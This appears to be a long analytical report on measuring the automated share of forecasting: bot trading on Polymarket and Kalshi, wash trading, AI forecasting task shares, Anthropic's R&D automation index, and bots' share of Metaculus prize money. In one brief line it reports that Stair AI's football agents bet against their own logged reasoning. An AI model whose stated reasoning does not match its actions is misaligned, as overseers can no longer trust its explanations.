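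To estimate those rates, a researcher could apply the rule to wallets whose operators are known. Companies like Stair AI could disclose their agents' wallets, and volunteers who trade by hand could disclose theirs. Polymarket and Kalshi could do better by checking which orders came through their APIs, although a person can use an API too.

Stair AI's agents would be a particularly useful test of Bitquery's rule. An AI that reads the news and makes a few bets a day will rarely place an order in every hour of the day, so the rule would usually class it as an ordinary trader. The estimated machine share could therefore be 63% of trades even if language models had made none of them. This is the estimate's biggest limitation for someone interested in AI forecasting.

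#### A smaller sample gives a different answer

Using its own classification system, 0xinsider labels 880 wallets as bots and 9,702 as human. The bots make up 8% of these wallets and account for 46% of their trading volume ($16.6 billion of $36.2 billion).

The sample includes only wallets that have traded in at least ten markets, which helps explain why bots are so much more common in it than in Bitquery's data. 0xinsider gives the bots' total profit as $114 million, but 880 bots with its stated average profit of $119,156 would have made $105 million.

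Studies that collect only recent activity can miss bots in another way. Pew collected data 15 times and could download at most 4,000 activities per wallet each time. Only 2% of wallets hit the limit, so it hardly affects Pew's description of typical users. But if swisstony had traded at its average rate over those six weeks, Pew would have captured less than a tenth of its trades. Using the same method to measure bots' trading volume would miss most of it.

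### Counting both sides of a trade

Because every trade has two sides, "the share of trading done by bots" can mean either the bots' share of all buying and selling or the share of trades that involve at least one bot.

Suppose bots do half of the buying and half of the selling, and the exchange matches traders at random. The chance that neither side is a bot is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so 75% of trades involve a bot. If bots do a fraction p of the trading on each side, the general formula is

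share of trades involving a bot = 1 − (1 − p)²

Matching isn't necessarily random, and the result can be anywhere from 50% to 100% when bots do half of the trading:

| Who trades with whom | Two bots | One bot | No bots | At least one bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots only with bots | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Random | 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Bots only with people | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Bitquery reports that machines did 30.8% of the trading by value in August 2026, and that trades with a machine on at least one side made up 48.6% of the value. If the first figure covers both sides of each trade, trades between two machines made up 13% of the value (2 × 30.8% − 48.6%). Random matching would have given 9.5%. Machines probably trade with each other more than chance would predict because they are concentrated in the same fast markets.

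Bots may also specialise as makers or takers. If they were 80% of makers and 20% of takers, they would still do half of all trading, but with makers and takers matched at random, 84% of trades would involve at least one bot. A study that looked only at takers would report an automated share of 20%.

Not all published volume figures count trades the same way. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) counts each trade once when it measures the size of an event, but counts it for both the maker and the taker when it measures wallets' activity. Dividing the bots' wallet volume by the event volume would therefore double their share. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count each trade once, as a purchase, so a bot that only sold would have no volume.

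### Fake volume

In wash trading, someone trades with themselves or an accomplice only to make a market look busy. This raises volume, but nobody takes on any real risk. A study by Columbia University researchers estimated that wash trading made up an average of 25% of buying and selling on Polymarket over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025). The study's figures were 45% for sports and 17% for elections, according to Fortune (2025). The study had not been peer reviewed when Bloomberg reported on it.

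Wash trading can distort the automated share a lot. Suppose a market has $100 million of volume, of which $25 million is wash trading by bots. If bots also do 20% of the remaining $75 million, they account for $40 million in total. Their share is 40% with the wash trades included and 20% without them.

Removing fake trades is difficult too. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe exclude buyers who trade mainly with a few partners. They square each partner's share of a wallet's volume, add the squares, and exclude buyers whose total is 0.5 or more. A wallet that splits its trading equally between two partners scores exactly 0.5.

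The filter removed 17.7% of wallets but only 3.9% of the money, far less than the Columbia estimate. It may miss wash traders who spread their trades over many wallets. It also removes anyone who has made just one trade with one partner, which probably explains why it excludes so many small accounts. Researchers should therefore report the bot share both with and without the suspicious trades.

### Why net profit doesn't give a share

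Bots' share of the profits on a prediction market can't be sensibly calculated, because traders' total profit before fees is zero. Levine (2026) explains in *The Robots Make the Predictions* that shares in companies can make investors richer as a group because the economy grows, while prediction markets lack this source of gains. They pay out only what traders put in.

Bitquery's figures for markets that opened and settled between August 11 and 19, 2026 show what goes wrong:

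| | Before fees | After fees |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-run wallets | −$472,989 | −$2,822,122 |
| Everyone else | +$772,098 | −$3,855,721 |
| Total | +$299,109 | −$6,677,843 |
| Machines' "share of profit" | −158% | 42% |

Traders' profits and losses should sum to zero before fees, so the $299,109 total is a small discrepancy on $860 million of trading. Dividing the machines' loss by that discrepancy gives −158%, which is not a meaningful share. The 42% after fees, which looks more reasonable, is a share of losses.

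A better measure is the bots' share of gross gains, which are the combined profits of all wallets that finished ahead. Suppose one bot gains $300, another loses $200, one person gains $100, and another loses $200. The net total is zero, so the bots' share of it is undefined. Gross gains are $400, of which bots made $300, or 75%. Bots also had half of the gross losses.

Both shares are necessary because gross gains increase with risk as well as skill. A trader who bet on Yes with one wallet and No with another could add to gross gains without making any money. In Bitquery's nine days of data, machines accounted for about one in seven of the wallets that made over $10,000 and about one in six of those that lost over $1,000. Only 34% of machines made a profit, compared with 38% of other wallets.

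Jia and Sun (2027) found in *Beyond Profit Rankings* that, across Polymarket as a whole, 69% of 1.54 million wallets lost money in 2026 and the most profitable 1% took 89% of all positive profits. These figures show how concentrated the gains were, but not how many of the winners were bots.

News reports have sometimes treated high-volume accounts and bots as the same. The Edge Singapore carried a Bloomberg analysis which found that most of the winners' profits on Polymarket since the start of 2025 went to what "look to be automated bots", while everyone else lost $131 million. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* reports that the $131 million went to the 5% of wallets with the most volume. The analysis covered about 2 million wallets, so that would be 100,000 accounts, eight times as many as Bitquery's rule identified. Many of them may be people who trade a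 lot.

The bots and humans in 0xinsider's sample made a combined profit of $243 million. Since one trader's gain is another's loss, most of the losers must be outside the sample. The bots' 47% share of that profit therefore applies only to a group of relatively successful wallets, not to the whole market.

### The winnings of individual AI traders

The best-known evidence that AI can beat prediction markets comes from individual accounts. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that FutureSearch had made 6% since June on its $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

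People heard about the second result because it was spectacular. The developer multiplied his money by about 55,000. Someone who made only fair bets, with no skill at all, would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. If a million people tried, we would expect up to 18 to succeed, and they would all be near the top of the rankings. This doesn't mean the developer was lucky, since skill would make such a result far more likely. But a list of the best returns doesn't show how many other people tried similar strategies with AI and lost their $35.

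It's also unclear whether Theo Summer, a cofounder of Preseen, automated his trading. Hürriyet Daily News says that he "used AI tools" to make the money. If he decided on the bets himself, he was a hybrid trader.

FutureSearch's gain is less extreme and comes from a system that bets on many questions, so it may be better evidence. But $6,000 over about three months is a small profit, and bets on related events can win or lose together. For example, Sethi and colleagues designed a bot and simulated its trading on 13 states in the 2020 US presidential election, with $1,000 for each state. It made 16%, but it would have lost money if Arizona and Wisconsin had gone the other way, which would have taken about 31,000 votes.

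In Jia and Sun's simulations, when a standard test treated related events as independent, up to 39% of the wallets it identified as skilled had no real advantage. Accounting for the connections between events reduced this to less than 1%.

A fair test of AI traders would select the accounts before anyone knew their results and follow all of them, including those that went broke. It would also record whether a person approved each trade.

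## Measuring which forecasting tasks are automated

Forecasting involves several separate tasks, and software may do all of one and none of another. A task share measures the fraction of these tasks that software has taken over, which the share of forecasts that come from bots doesn't show. This measure follows from the view that it's better to split forecasting into parts than to ask whether AI beats humans at the whole.

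Most of the work on a forecasting platform consists of seven tasks: writing the question, researching it, finding base rates, judging the probability, updating the forecast, explaining it, and resolving the question once the outcome is known. The platform usually writes and resolves the questions, and forecasters do the other five tasks.

### Writing questions

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of automated question writing. In the autumn of 2025, the researchers, who work at FutureSearch, had AI agents write questions that would resolve by the end of that year.

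The process started with 2,500 seeds, which are pieces of text that each suggest a topic. Of these, 2,000 were news articles and 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. For each seed, an agent searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions. Another agent then rewrote each question with exact definitions, a deadline and a source that would settle it. The web search was essential because, without it, models wrote questions such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when it had already been moved to 2026.

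More agents then checked every question. One rated whether extra research and better judgement would improve a forecast, another looked for ambiguous wording, and a third assessed whether an AI could find the answer later. A question needed the top rating from all three. A program then removed duplicates, which left 1,499 of the 14,073 questions. The system can discard more than eight questions for each one it keeps because checking a question is much easier than writing a good one.

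Outside experts rated 149 of the questions. They accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. (The paper gives the number accepted as 122, but only 112 fits the percentage and the total.)

An expert also resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found three that had to be annulled. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the named source never published what the other two required. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the system's questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus historically. They conclude that the system matches or exceeds human question writers, but the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so there may be no difference. Metaculus questions also often stay open much longer, which leaves more time for problems to arise.

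A low annulment rate only means that the questions have answers. The experts judged about a quarter of the questions they rated not good enough to accept.

Metaculus already lets software write and resolve all the questions in MiniBench, its fortnightly bot contest. Each round has about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. If rounds run all year, MiniBench has about 1,560 questions, more than the 900 to 1,500 in the three main bot tournaments. Metaculus expects the automation to make MiniBench's results slightly noisier, which is acceptable in a contest meant to give bot makers quick feedback. People still do some of this work elsewhere; Astral Codex Ten, for example, asks its readers to suggest questions for its 2027 contest.

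### Research, base rates and judgement

Software probably saves the most time on research. De Neufville wrote in August 2026 that an AI can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question in the Metaculus Cup, Preseen's agent interpreted election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he isn't neutral, but a year earlier he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

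The agents still can't read everything that people can. De Neufville says web pages that depend on JavaScript are a particular obstacle. Bosse and colleagues found that most agents struggle with search forms, with data that loads only after a click, and with exact values in long PDFs. The agents usually find the information they need anyway, because most facts of interest appear in several places.

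De Neufville also thinks AI has an advantage in finding base rates. People often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, but an AI is fast enough to base nearly every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened.

The models in the FutureSearch experiment did not make full use of this advantage. Only 29% of the questions resolved Yes, but the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No. A forecaster who knew that roughly 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes could have corrected much of this overestimate. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

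Judgement is hard to isolate, because a forecaster with better research can look like one with better judgement. The FutureSearch team separated the two by running them as different stages. One model searched the web and wrote up the evidence. A model then turned that evidence into a probability without searching any further, so several models could judge the same evidence:

| Model that did the research | Model that judged the probability | Brier score |
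|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 |

The evidence was the same in all three rows, so the differences come from how well the models judged it. More research also helped. When agents broke 500 of the questions into smaller ones and researched those too, Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Part of that gain may come from fresher news, since the agents did the extra research two days later.

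A platform could use the same design to measure how much human judgement still adds, by giving Pro forecasters and a model the same AI-written research and comparing the accuracy of their probabilities. If the Pros did no better, there would be little reason to keep a person at this stage.

De Neufville thinks there are still reasons for people to supervise AI forecasters, which sometimes apply probability incorrectly, give too much weight to their own reasoning, or miss connections that other forecasters would make. He points out that people have the same problems. In his view, AI is now clearly a useful forecasting tool, but how much human supervision it needs is still an open question.

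### Updating and explaining

Software can follow a question for months, a task that would bore a person. For a question about the Pope, Preseen's agent monitored Vatican newsletters for news of his travel plans. Metaculus's main bot tournaments can't measure how well bots update their forecasts, because the questions close after ninety minutes. Its Market Pulse tournament is a better test, since bots have to keep updating while a question is open.

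The number of updates is a poor guide to how well software does this task. A bot that reruns every morning may change its forecast when nothing has happened, just because its model's answers vary. A better measure would be whether the bot's forecast moves in the right direction after important news.

Software writes all of the explanations in Metaculus's bot tournaments, but it is less clear how useful they are. De Neufville argues that people making decisions need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. An explanation can also not match the forecast, as when Stair AI's football agents bet against their own logged reasoning.

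### Resolving questions

Bosse and colleagues used three agents running Gemini 3 Pro to resolve their 1,499 questions. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker on the 131 questions where the three disagreed. An expert with AI assistance took 13 minutes on average to resolve a question, so resolving the whole set that way would have taken about 325 hours.

The expert who checked 100 of the resolutions found four errors. The system had given two questions the wrong answer and had answered two others that it should have annulled. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

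Annulment is the system's main weakness. The system caught only one of the three questions in the sample that needed annulling. Across the whole set it annulled five, but the sample's rate suggests about 45 needed it. All five came from the tiebreaker, because Gemini tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source.

The agents also had trouble confirming that something obscure hadn't happened. A lack of news articles is enough to rule out a US attack on Greenland, but not the addition of five names to a US sanctions list, and the Gemini agents got the sanctions question wrong.

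A few wrongly recorded outcomes can distort a close contest. Suppose one team gives the true outcome a 90% probability on every question and another gives it 80%. If the platform records the wrong outcome on 2% of questions, the first team loses an average of 4.4 points per question and the second loses 2.8. This shrinks the first team's lead by 1.6 points, which is more than the gap between the bots and the Pros in spring 2026.

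### Calculating the task share

A team that wants to know its task share can list its tasks, record how many hours each one took before automation, and grade each task. The grade is 0 if a person does the task, 0.5 if an AI does some of it and a person makes the decisions, and 1 if software does it alone. These grades are coarser than the six levels for hybrid forecasts, but they are easier to apply to tasks as different as research and resolution. The task share is then the average grade, weighted by hours:

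task share = sum of (hours × grade) ÷ sum of hours

Here is an invented example, for a question that used to take ten hours:

| Task | Hours before automation | Grade | Hours × grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Research | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Finding base rates | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Judging the probability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Updating | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Explaining | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
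| Resolving the question | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 7.5 |

The task share is 7.5 ÷ 10, or 75%. If every task counted equally, it would be 4 ÷ 7, or 57%. Weighting by hours gives a higher result because software does the two longest tasks, research and updating, by itself.

Weighting tasks by hours is usually better than counting them, because the count depends on how finely someone divides the list. If the team split research into searching, reading, translating and checking sources, and software did all four, the share by number of tasks would rise from 57% to 70%, while the share by hours would stay at 75%.

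The grades should describe how much the team automates now, rather than how much it could. The FutureSearch experiment and MiniBench show that software can resolve questions, but the grade for that task is 0 here because a person still does it.

As with hybrid forecasts, the team should also publish the lowest and highest values for the share. It would be 65% if the tasks graded 0.5 counted as 0, and 85% if they counted as 1.

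Graders should spend most of their time on the longest tasks, because those grades affect the task share most. If another grader thought that a person was still making decisions during research, the grade for that task would drop to 0.5 and the task share to 55%. The same half-point disagreement about explaining would change the share by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Fixed or current hours

Weighting tasks by how much time people spend on them today can give absurd results. Suppose the person in the example now spends an hour on judging, half an hour each on writing the question, finding base rates and resolving the question, and no time on research, updating or explaining. With these hours as weights, the task share is 20%. If the team then automated base rates completely, that task would also have zero weight and the share would fall to 12.5%, even though software was doing more of the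 work.

Fixed hours avoid this, but they become outdated. If AI makes daily updates easy, a question may get ninety updates where it used to get two, but the weight for updating would still be two hours. The result then measures the share of the old job that software has taken over, which may be quite different from its share of the current work.

It can also be hard to find out how long a task took before AI. The 13 minutes an expert took to resolve a question isn't a true baseline, because the expert had help from AI. Forecasters who have always used AI can't say how long their research would take without it. One alternative is to ask an AI for an estimate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic had Claude read transcripts of its own conversations and estimate how long each task would take a person. Such estimates are convenient, but someone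 should check a sample of them against real timings.

Machine hours are easy to record but aren't a good substitute. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, the AI agents that Anthropic employees work with interactively ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Counting an agent's hour as equal to a person's would make the work 86% automated. Anthropic itself gives a much lower figure for its research, which is covered under the next measure.

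### Grading tasks in AI research

AI research has the same measurement problem as forecasting, and two organisations have tried to solve it. The research institute Epoch AI drew up a list of tasks and a grading scale, and Anthropic used the scale to measure automation in its own work.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they appear. The title refers to O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. Epoch found O\*NET's descriptions too vague for this purpose. For example, one task for computer researchers is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

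Epoch grades each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

Epoch splits a task when its parts could plausibly become automated at very different times. This rule would be useful in forecasting too. Suppose half an hour of the four hours of research in the example involves websites that only a person can operate. If the team makes this a separate task and grades it 0, the task share falls from 75% to 70%.

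Epoch AI says that its grades, which are its own staff's impressions of what AI can do, are subjective. Anthropic instead looked at records of what its staff and its AI had done, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. It published the results in September 2026 as an R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

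The index became known for one number: Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint also reports that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. The same results can produce very different shares:

| How the work counts | Automated share |
|---|---|
| Only fully autonomous work (level 5) | 0% |
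| Work that AI leads (level 4 or above) | 26% |
| Average of the grades 0, 0.5 and 1 used for forecasting | 45–50% |
| Average with each level worth 0.2 more than the last | 59–65% |
| Work where AI at least collaborates (level 3 or above) | Over 90% |

The two averages are ranges because the published figures don't show how the remaining work, less than 10%, divides between the lower levels.

The choice of measure also affects how fast automation seems to advance. If a quarter of the work moves from level 3 to level 4, the share that AI leads rises by 25 percentage points, but the average in the fourth row rises by only 5. Anthropic's large increase since February could therefore come from many tasks crossing one threshold. Only the share of work at each level would show whether it did.

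#### When AI does the grading

Anthropic used its own models to rate its AI R&D work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

Small errors could change the result a lot, because so much of the work is just below the threshold. Suppose 90% of the work really was at level 3 or above, and the models wrongly put one in ten level-3 tasks at level 4 but made no other mistakes. Claude would then have led about 19% of all the work instead of 26%. Errors in the other direction would mean the true figure was higher.

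People can check the AI's grades with an audit like the one for hidden AI use, by grading a random sample of the same records without seeing how the AI graded them. Two people should grade each item, because if they often disagreed, it would mean that the definitions are too vague for an AI to follow either.

Outside graders would be more credible than a company's own staff, but they depend on the company for access. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did get access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its main finding, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that development was running about twice as fast as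 a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

Anthropic's cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Forecasting platforms have less to redact, since questions, forecasts and bots' comments on Metaculus are mostly public already. Outsiders could therefore grade much of the writing, updating and explaining themselves, but they would still need the makers' cooperation to see how a bot or a person did the research.

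### New tasks and the last human task

Automation also creates work that wasn't on the original list of tasks. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Instead, employees build tools to keep track of what the agents do, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work".

Automation also creates new tasks in forecasting, such as checking an AI's sources or fixing a bot that has stopped submitting. Suppose the person in the example now spends an hour reviewing the AI's research. Adding that hour to the list with a grade of 0 lowers the task share from 75% to 68% (7.5 ÷ 11). Leaving it out would exaggerate how much time automation had saved. The safest approach is to publish the share for the original list and list the new tasks separately.

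Old tasks can also disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise findings, which AI researchers may not need if they communicate in other ways. Likewise, if one program requests a forecast from another and uses only the number, there may be no need to explain the forecast.

Whatever people still do can become a bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does:

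speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part became. However large s gets, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began producing code faster than people could review it.

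In the forecasting example, the task share can stand in for p if a grade of 0.5 means that a person needs half as long as before. If software also works almost instantly, one person's output in a 40-hour week depends only on the human work left:

| Human time left per question | Task share | Questions per week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0% | 4 |
| 2.5 hours | 75% | 16 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 40 |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 80 |

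Automating the first 75% of the work adds 12 questions a week, while going from 90% to 95% adds 40. The extra hour of review would cut weekly output at the 75% stage from 16 questions to 11.

Such limits substantially reduced Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on the wider economy. According to The Decoder, the company first estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. Allowing for tasks that Claude fails at reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up reduced it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

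A forecasting team could face both problems. Its research may be fully automated but wrong in one case out of twenty, so it should report error rates next to its grades. If it automated everything except the hour a forecaster spends judging each question, its task share would be 90%, but each forecaster still couldn't handle more than 40 questions a week.

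## Computing the share of prize money that bots win

Prize share is the fraction of a contest's prize money that goes to bots. Prizes can be divided into shares because none are negative, unlike profits on prediction markets, which sum to zero before fees. Metaculus publishes its prize rule and its leaderboards, so prize share is easy to calculate. The same calculation shows what bots would have won in a contest that didn't let them collect prizes.

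### How Metaculus divides a prize pool

Sylvain, in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, sets out the rule that Metaculus adopted in early 2024. An entrant's total score is the sum of their peer scores, with zero for any question they skip. Their take is the square of that total, or zero if the total is negative. Each entrant then receives

prize = prize pool × entrant's take ÷ sum of all takes

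Sylvain's example has five forecasters, 30 questions and a pool of $1,000. The best forecaster averages +40 per question, which gives a total of 1,200, a take of 1,440,000 and a prize of $762. A second is equally good but joins halfway through, so their total is 600, their take is 360,000 and their prize is $190. A third averages +10 and wins $48. The other two have negative totals and win nothing.

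If the late entrant were the only bot, the bot share of the prize money would be 19%. If it had joined at the start and the other scores had stayed the same, the share would have been 48%. Prize share therefore depends heavily on how many questions bots answer as well as on how good their answers are.

The rule matches real payouts. In Metaculus's Q3 2024 bot tournament, the winner's total was 3,833.4. Squaring that gives 14.69 million, which the leaderboard lists as the winner's take. All the takes add up to about 98.4 million, so the winner should get about 14.9% of the $30,000 pool. The leaderboard lists the prize as $4,477.

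The next season's winner scored only slightly higher, with a total of 4,020.4. The prize pool was the same size, but Metaculus lists a prize of $9,658, more than twice the previous winner's. The other entrants scored much lower that season, so the takes added up to only about 50 million and the winner got a larger share.

Some accounts have a score but no take. For example, the fourth-place account in Q3 2024 was a bot that Metaculus ran, and it was ineligible for prizes. If it had been eligible, it would have earned about $3,080 for its score of 3,355.2, and the winner's prize would have fallen to about $4,020.

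### Why Metaculus squares the scores

Metaculus first considered making prizes proportional to the total score. According to Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, this gave every forecaster a very small part of the pool. Under the system in use at the time, by contrast, a single person had won more than 90% of the money in some tournaments.

Squaring is a compromise. When Metaculus applied it to past tournaments, it found that the best forecaster would have won 21% of the pool on average, compared with 41% under the old system, and the top ten would have won 73%, compared with 61%.

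Metaculus also wanted to reward people for joining early without making it pointless to join late. Someone who joins halfway through gets about half the total score and therefore about a quarter of the take. The main alternative was an exponential rule, under which prizes grow even faster with the score. The version of this rule that concentrated prizes about as much as Metaculus wanted would have left a good forecaster who joined halfway through with only 3% of their full prize.

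Another test was whether adding easy questions would change the prizes. Suppose a tournament adds five questions like "Will the sun rise tomorrow?" and everyone answers 99.9%. Under Metaculus's Baseline score, which compares each forecast with a fixed starting point rather than with other entrants' forecasts, everyone would gain about 100 points per question. In Sylvain's example, the five questions raise a forecaster's squared total from 1.44 million to 2.89 million. Peer scores are zero when everyone gives the same answer, so the take stays at 360,000.

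Adding the same number of points to every entrant's total makes the totals closer in relative terms, so weaker entrants get more of the prize money. With Baseline scores, an organiser could change the bots' share just by adding easy questions.

### When eligibility decides the answer

Under Metaculus's general rules, bots can't win prizes unless a contest specifically allows it. In summer 2026, the main contests each had a different policy, according to Metaculus:

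| Contest | Prize pool | Who could win | Bots' prize share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer bot tournament | $50,000 | Bots only | 100% |
| Metaculus Cup | $5,000 | People only | 0% |
| Market Pulse | $7,500 | Both | 0–100% |
| All three | $62,500 | | 80–92% |

Before anyone made a forecast, bots were certain to receive between 80% and 92% of the combined $62,500. They would get $50,000 if they won nothing in Market Pulse and $57,500 if they won all of its prize money.

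Including eight of the two-week MiniBench rounds, which each pay bots $1,000, would raise the bots' share even further, to 82–93%. Over a full year, Metaculus offers $175,000 in its bot tournaments, compared with $15,000 in three seasons of the Cup. These amounts reflect how much Metaculus wants to spend on testing AI.

Changes to a human contest can also affect the combined share. In autumn 2026, Metaculus promised to add $2,500 to the Cup's pool if the Community Prediction beat a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. If the other pools stayed at their summer levels, the extra $2,500 would lower the range to 77–88%, even though the bet has nothing to do with the bots' performance.

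When Metaculus announced the Cup series, it divided the $5,000 into a forecasting prize and a prize for the ten best comments. The comment prizes can go to people whose forecasts were wrong, so they don't belong in a calculation of the share that bots win. Hindustan Times says that people shared the summer Cup's money in proportion to their points, but under the published rule the forecasting prizes are proportional to the square of the points.

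People can use AI in human contests, so some of the Cup's prize money may have gone to human-AI hybrids even though bots won 0% of it.

### Contests that people and bots can both win

Of the three summer contests, only Market Pulse could show how bots do against people for money. Metaculus notes that bots have been eligible for Market Pulse prizes since the third quarter of 2025. The bots' actual share of the prize money is the total paid to bot accounts divided by the total paid to everyone. But the contest's questions are mostly about stock prices, market volatility and company earnings, and bots might do much better or worse in a contest about elections or wars.

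The prediction contest that Metaculus runs with Astral Codex Ten covers a wider range of subjects, and most of its participants in 2025 were human. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* reports that GreeneiBot2 came ninth out of 2,975 that year, and metac-o1+asknews, one of Metaculus's own bots, came eleventh.

These placings earned the two bots only a small share of the prize money. Astral Codex Ten says the winners it named, including both bots, got about $100 each. If the pool was $10,000, as it was the following year, the two bots won about 2% of it between them. Other bots may have won smaller prizes, so the total for all bots could be higher.

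The 2027 contest should be a better test. Astral Codex Ten has announced a $10,000 prize pool for it that is open to AI agents. Everyone will answer roughly the same 35 questions, so a final leaderboard with reliable bot labels would be enough to calculate the actual share of prize money that bots win.

### What bots would have won against the Pros

Metaculus's spring 2026 results can be used to estimate how bots would have done in a mixed contest against very good human forecasters. Metaculus ranked the ten Pros and all the bots as individuals on the 99 questions they shared. The top 20 consisted of all ten Pros and ten bots. The Pros' total scores ranged from 1,840 to 2,505. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, scored 1,926, and the bot in 20th place scored 1,205.

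This combined ranking had no prize money. Under the rule, the ten Pros' takes add up to 49.8 million and the ten bots' takes add up to 24.9 million, so bots would have won 24.9 ÷ 74.7, or 33%, of the money.

The averages show why. The average bot in the top 20 scored 70% as much as the average Pro. Squaring turns 70% into 49%, so bots would have won roughly 50 cents for every dollar that went to the Pros. Other prize rules would have produced very different shares from the same forecasts:

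| Prize rule | Bots' share among the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Proportional to the total score | 41% |
| Proportional to the square of the total score | 33% |
| Exponential rule that Metaculus rejected | 13% |
| Winner takes all | 0% |

(The exponential rule here raises *e* to the power of 0.3 times the average score per question.)

Pros held the first nine places, so the more a rule favours the top places, the less the bots win. Such a rule can instead raise the bots' share when a bot leads. On August 20, the top five in the summer Cup were three bots and two people, according to de Neufville. If those five had divided the money, bots would have won 59% with or without squaring the scores, and 100% if the winner took all. Bots actually won nothing because they weren't eligible for prizes. Even if they had been, their share of the whole pool would probably have been below 59%, because most of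 the other entrants were people.

#### Why the bots' share could be higher

The 33% is a lower bound on the share bots would have won under this rule. All ten Pros were in the top 20, so everyone ranked lower was a bot, and any of them with a positive total would have added to the bots' winnings. For example, 20 more bots with 800 points each would have raised the bots' share to 43%.

Several bots also missed questions. Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score than six of the Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th. If everyone in the top 20 had answered all 99 questions and kept their average score, Preseen-Chestnut would have come fifth and the bots' share would have been 38%. This calculation slightly favors the bots, because an average from fewer questions is more likely to be high by luck.

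An eligibility rule could have lowered the share instead. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Spring 2026* allows each user only one prize-eligible bot, and Preseen had two bots in the top 20. Without Preseen-Chestnut, the share would have been 31%.

Luck could also have changed the bots' share by several percentage points. GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5 points per question, with a 95% interval from 14.4 to 26.5. Replacing its average with either end of that interval, with everyone else's score unchanged, moves the bots' share to 32% or 35%. The other 19 totals are also uncertain.

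#### Why a close team contest gives an uneven split

Bots won only a third of the money in a season when the bot team scored almost the same as the Pro team, partly because prizes go to individuals. The bot team's combined forecast can be better than any of its members' forecasts, but the prize calculation doesn't count it.

Unlike the bots, the Pros in Metaculus's comparison also worked together, so each Pro's individual forecast could reflect what the others knew. With the same people and programs, bots might have won a larger share in a contest that kept everyone's forecasts hidden.

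The individual results were closer in summer 2026. Wilson reports that Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten in spring. That left four bots in the top ten, up from one. A winner-takes-all rule would have hidden this improvement, because the bots' share would have been zero in both seasons.

### How extra bots change the result

Suppose someone had entered five more copies of GreeneiBot2 in the spring comparison, and everyone else's score had stayed the same. Each copy would have had a take of 3.7 million. The bots' total would have risen from 24.9 million to 43.5 million, and their share from 33% to 47%, even though no bot had become better at forecasting.

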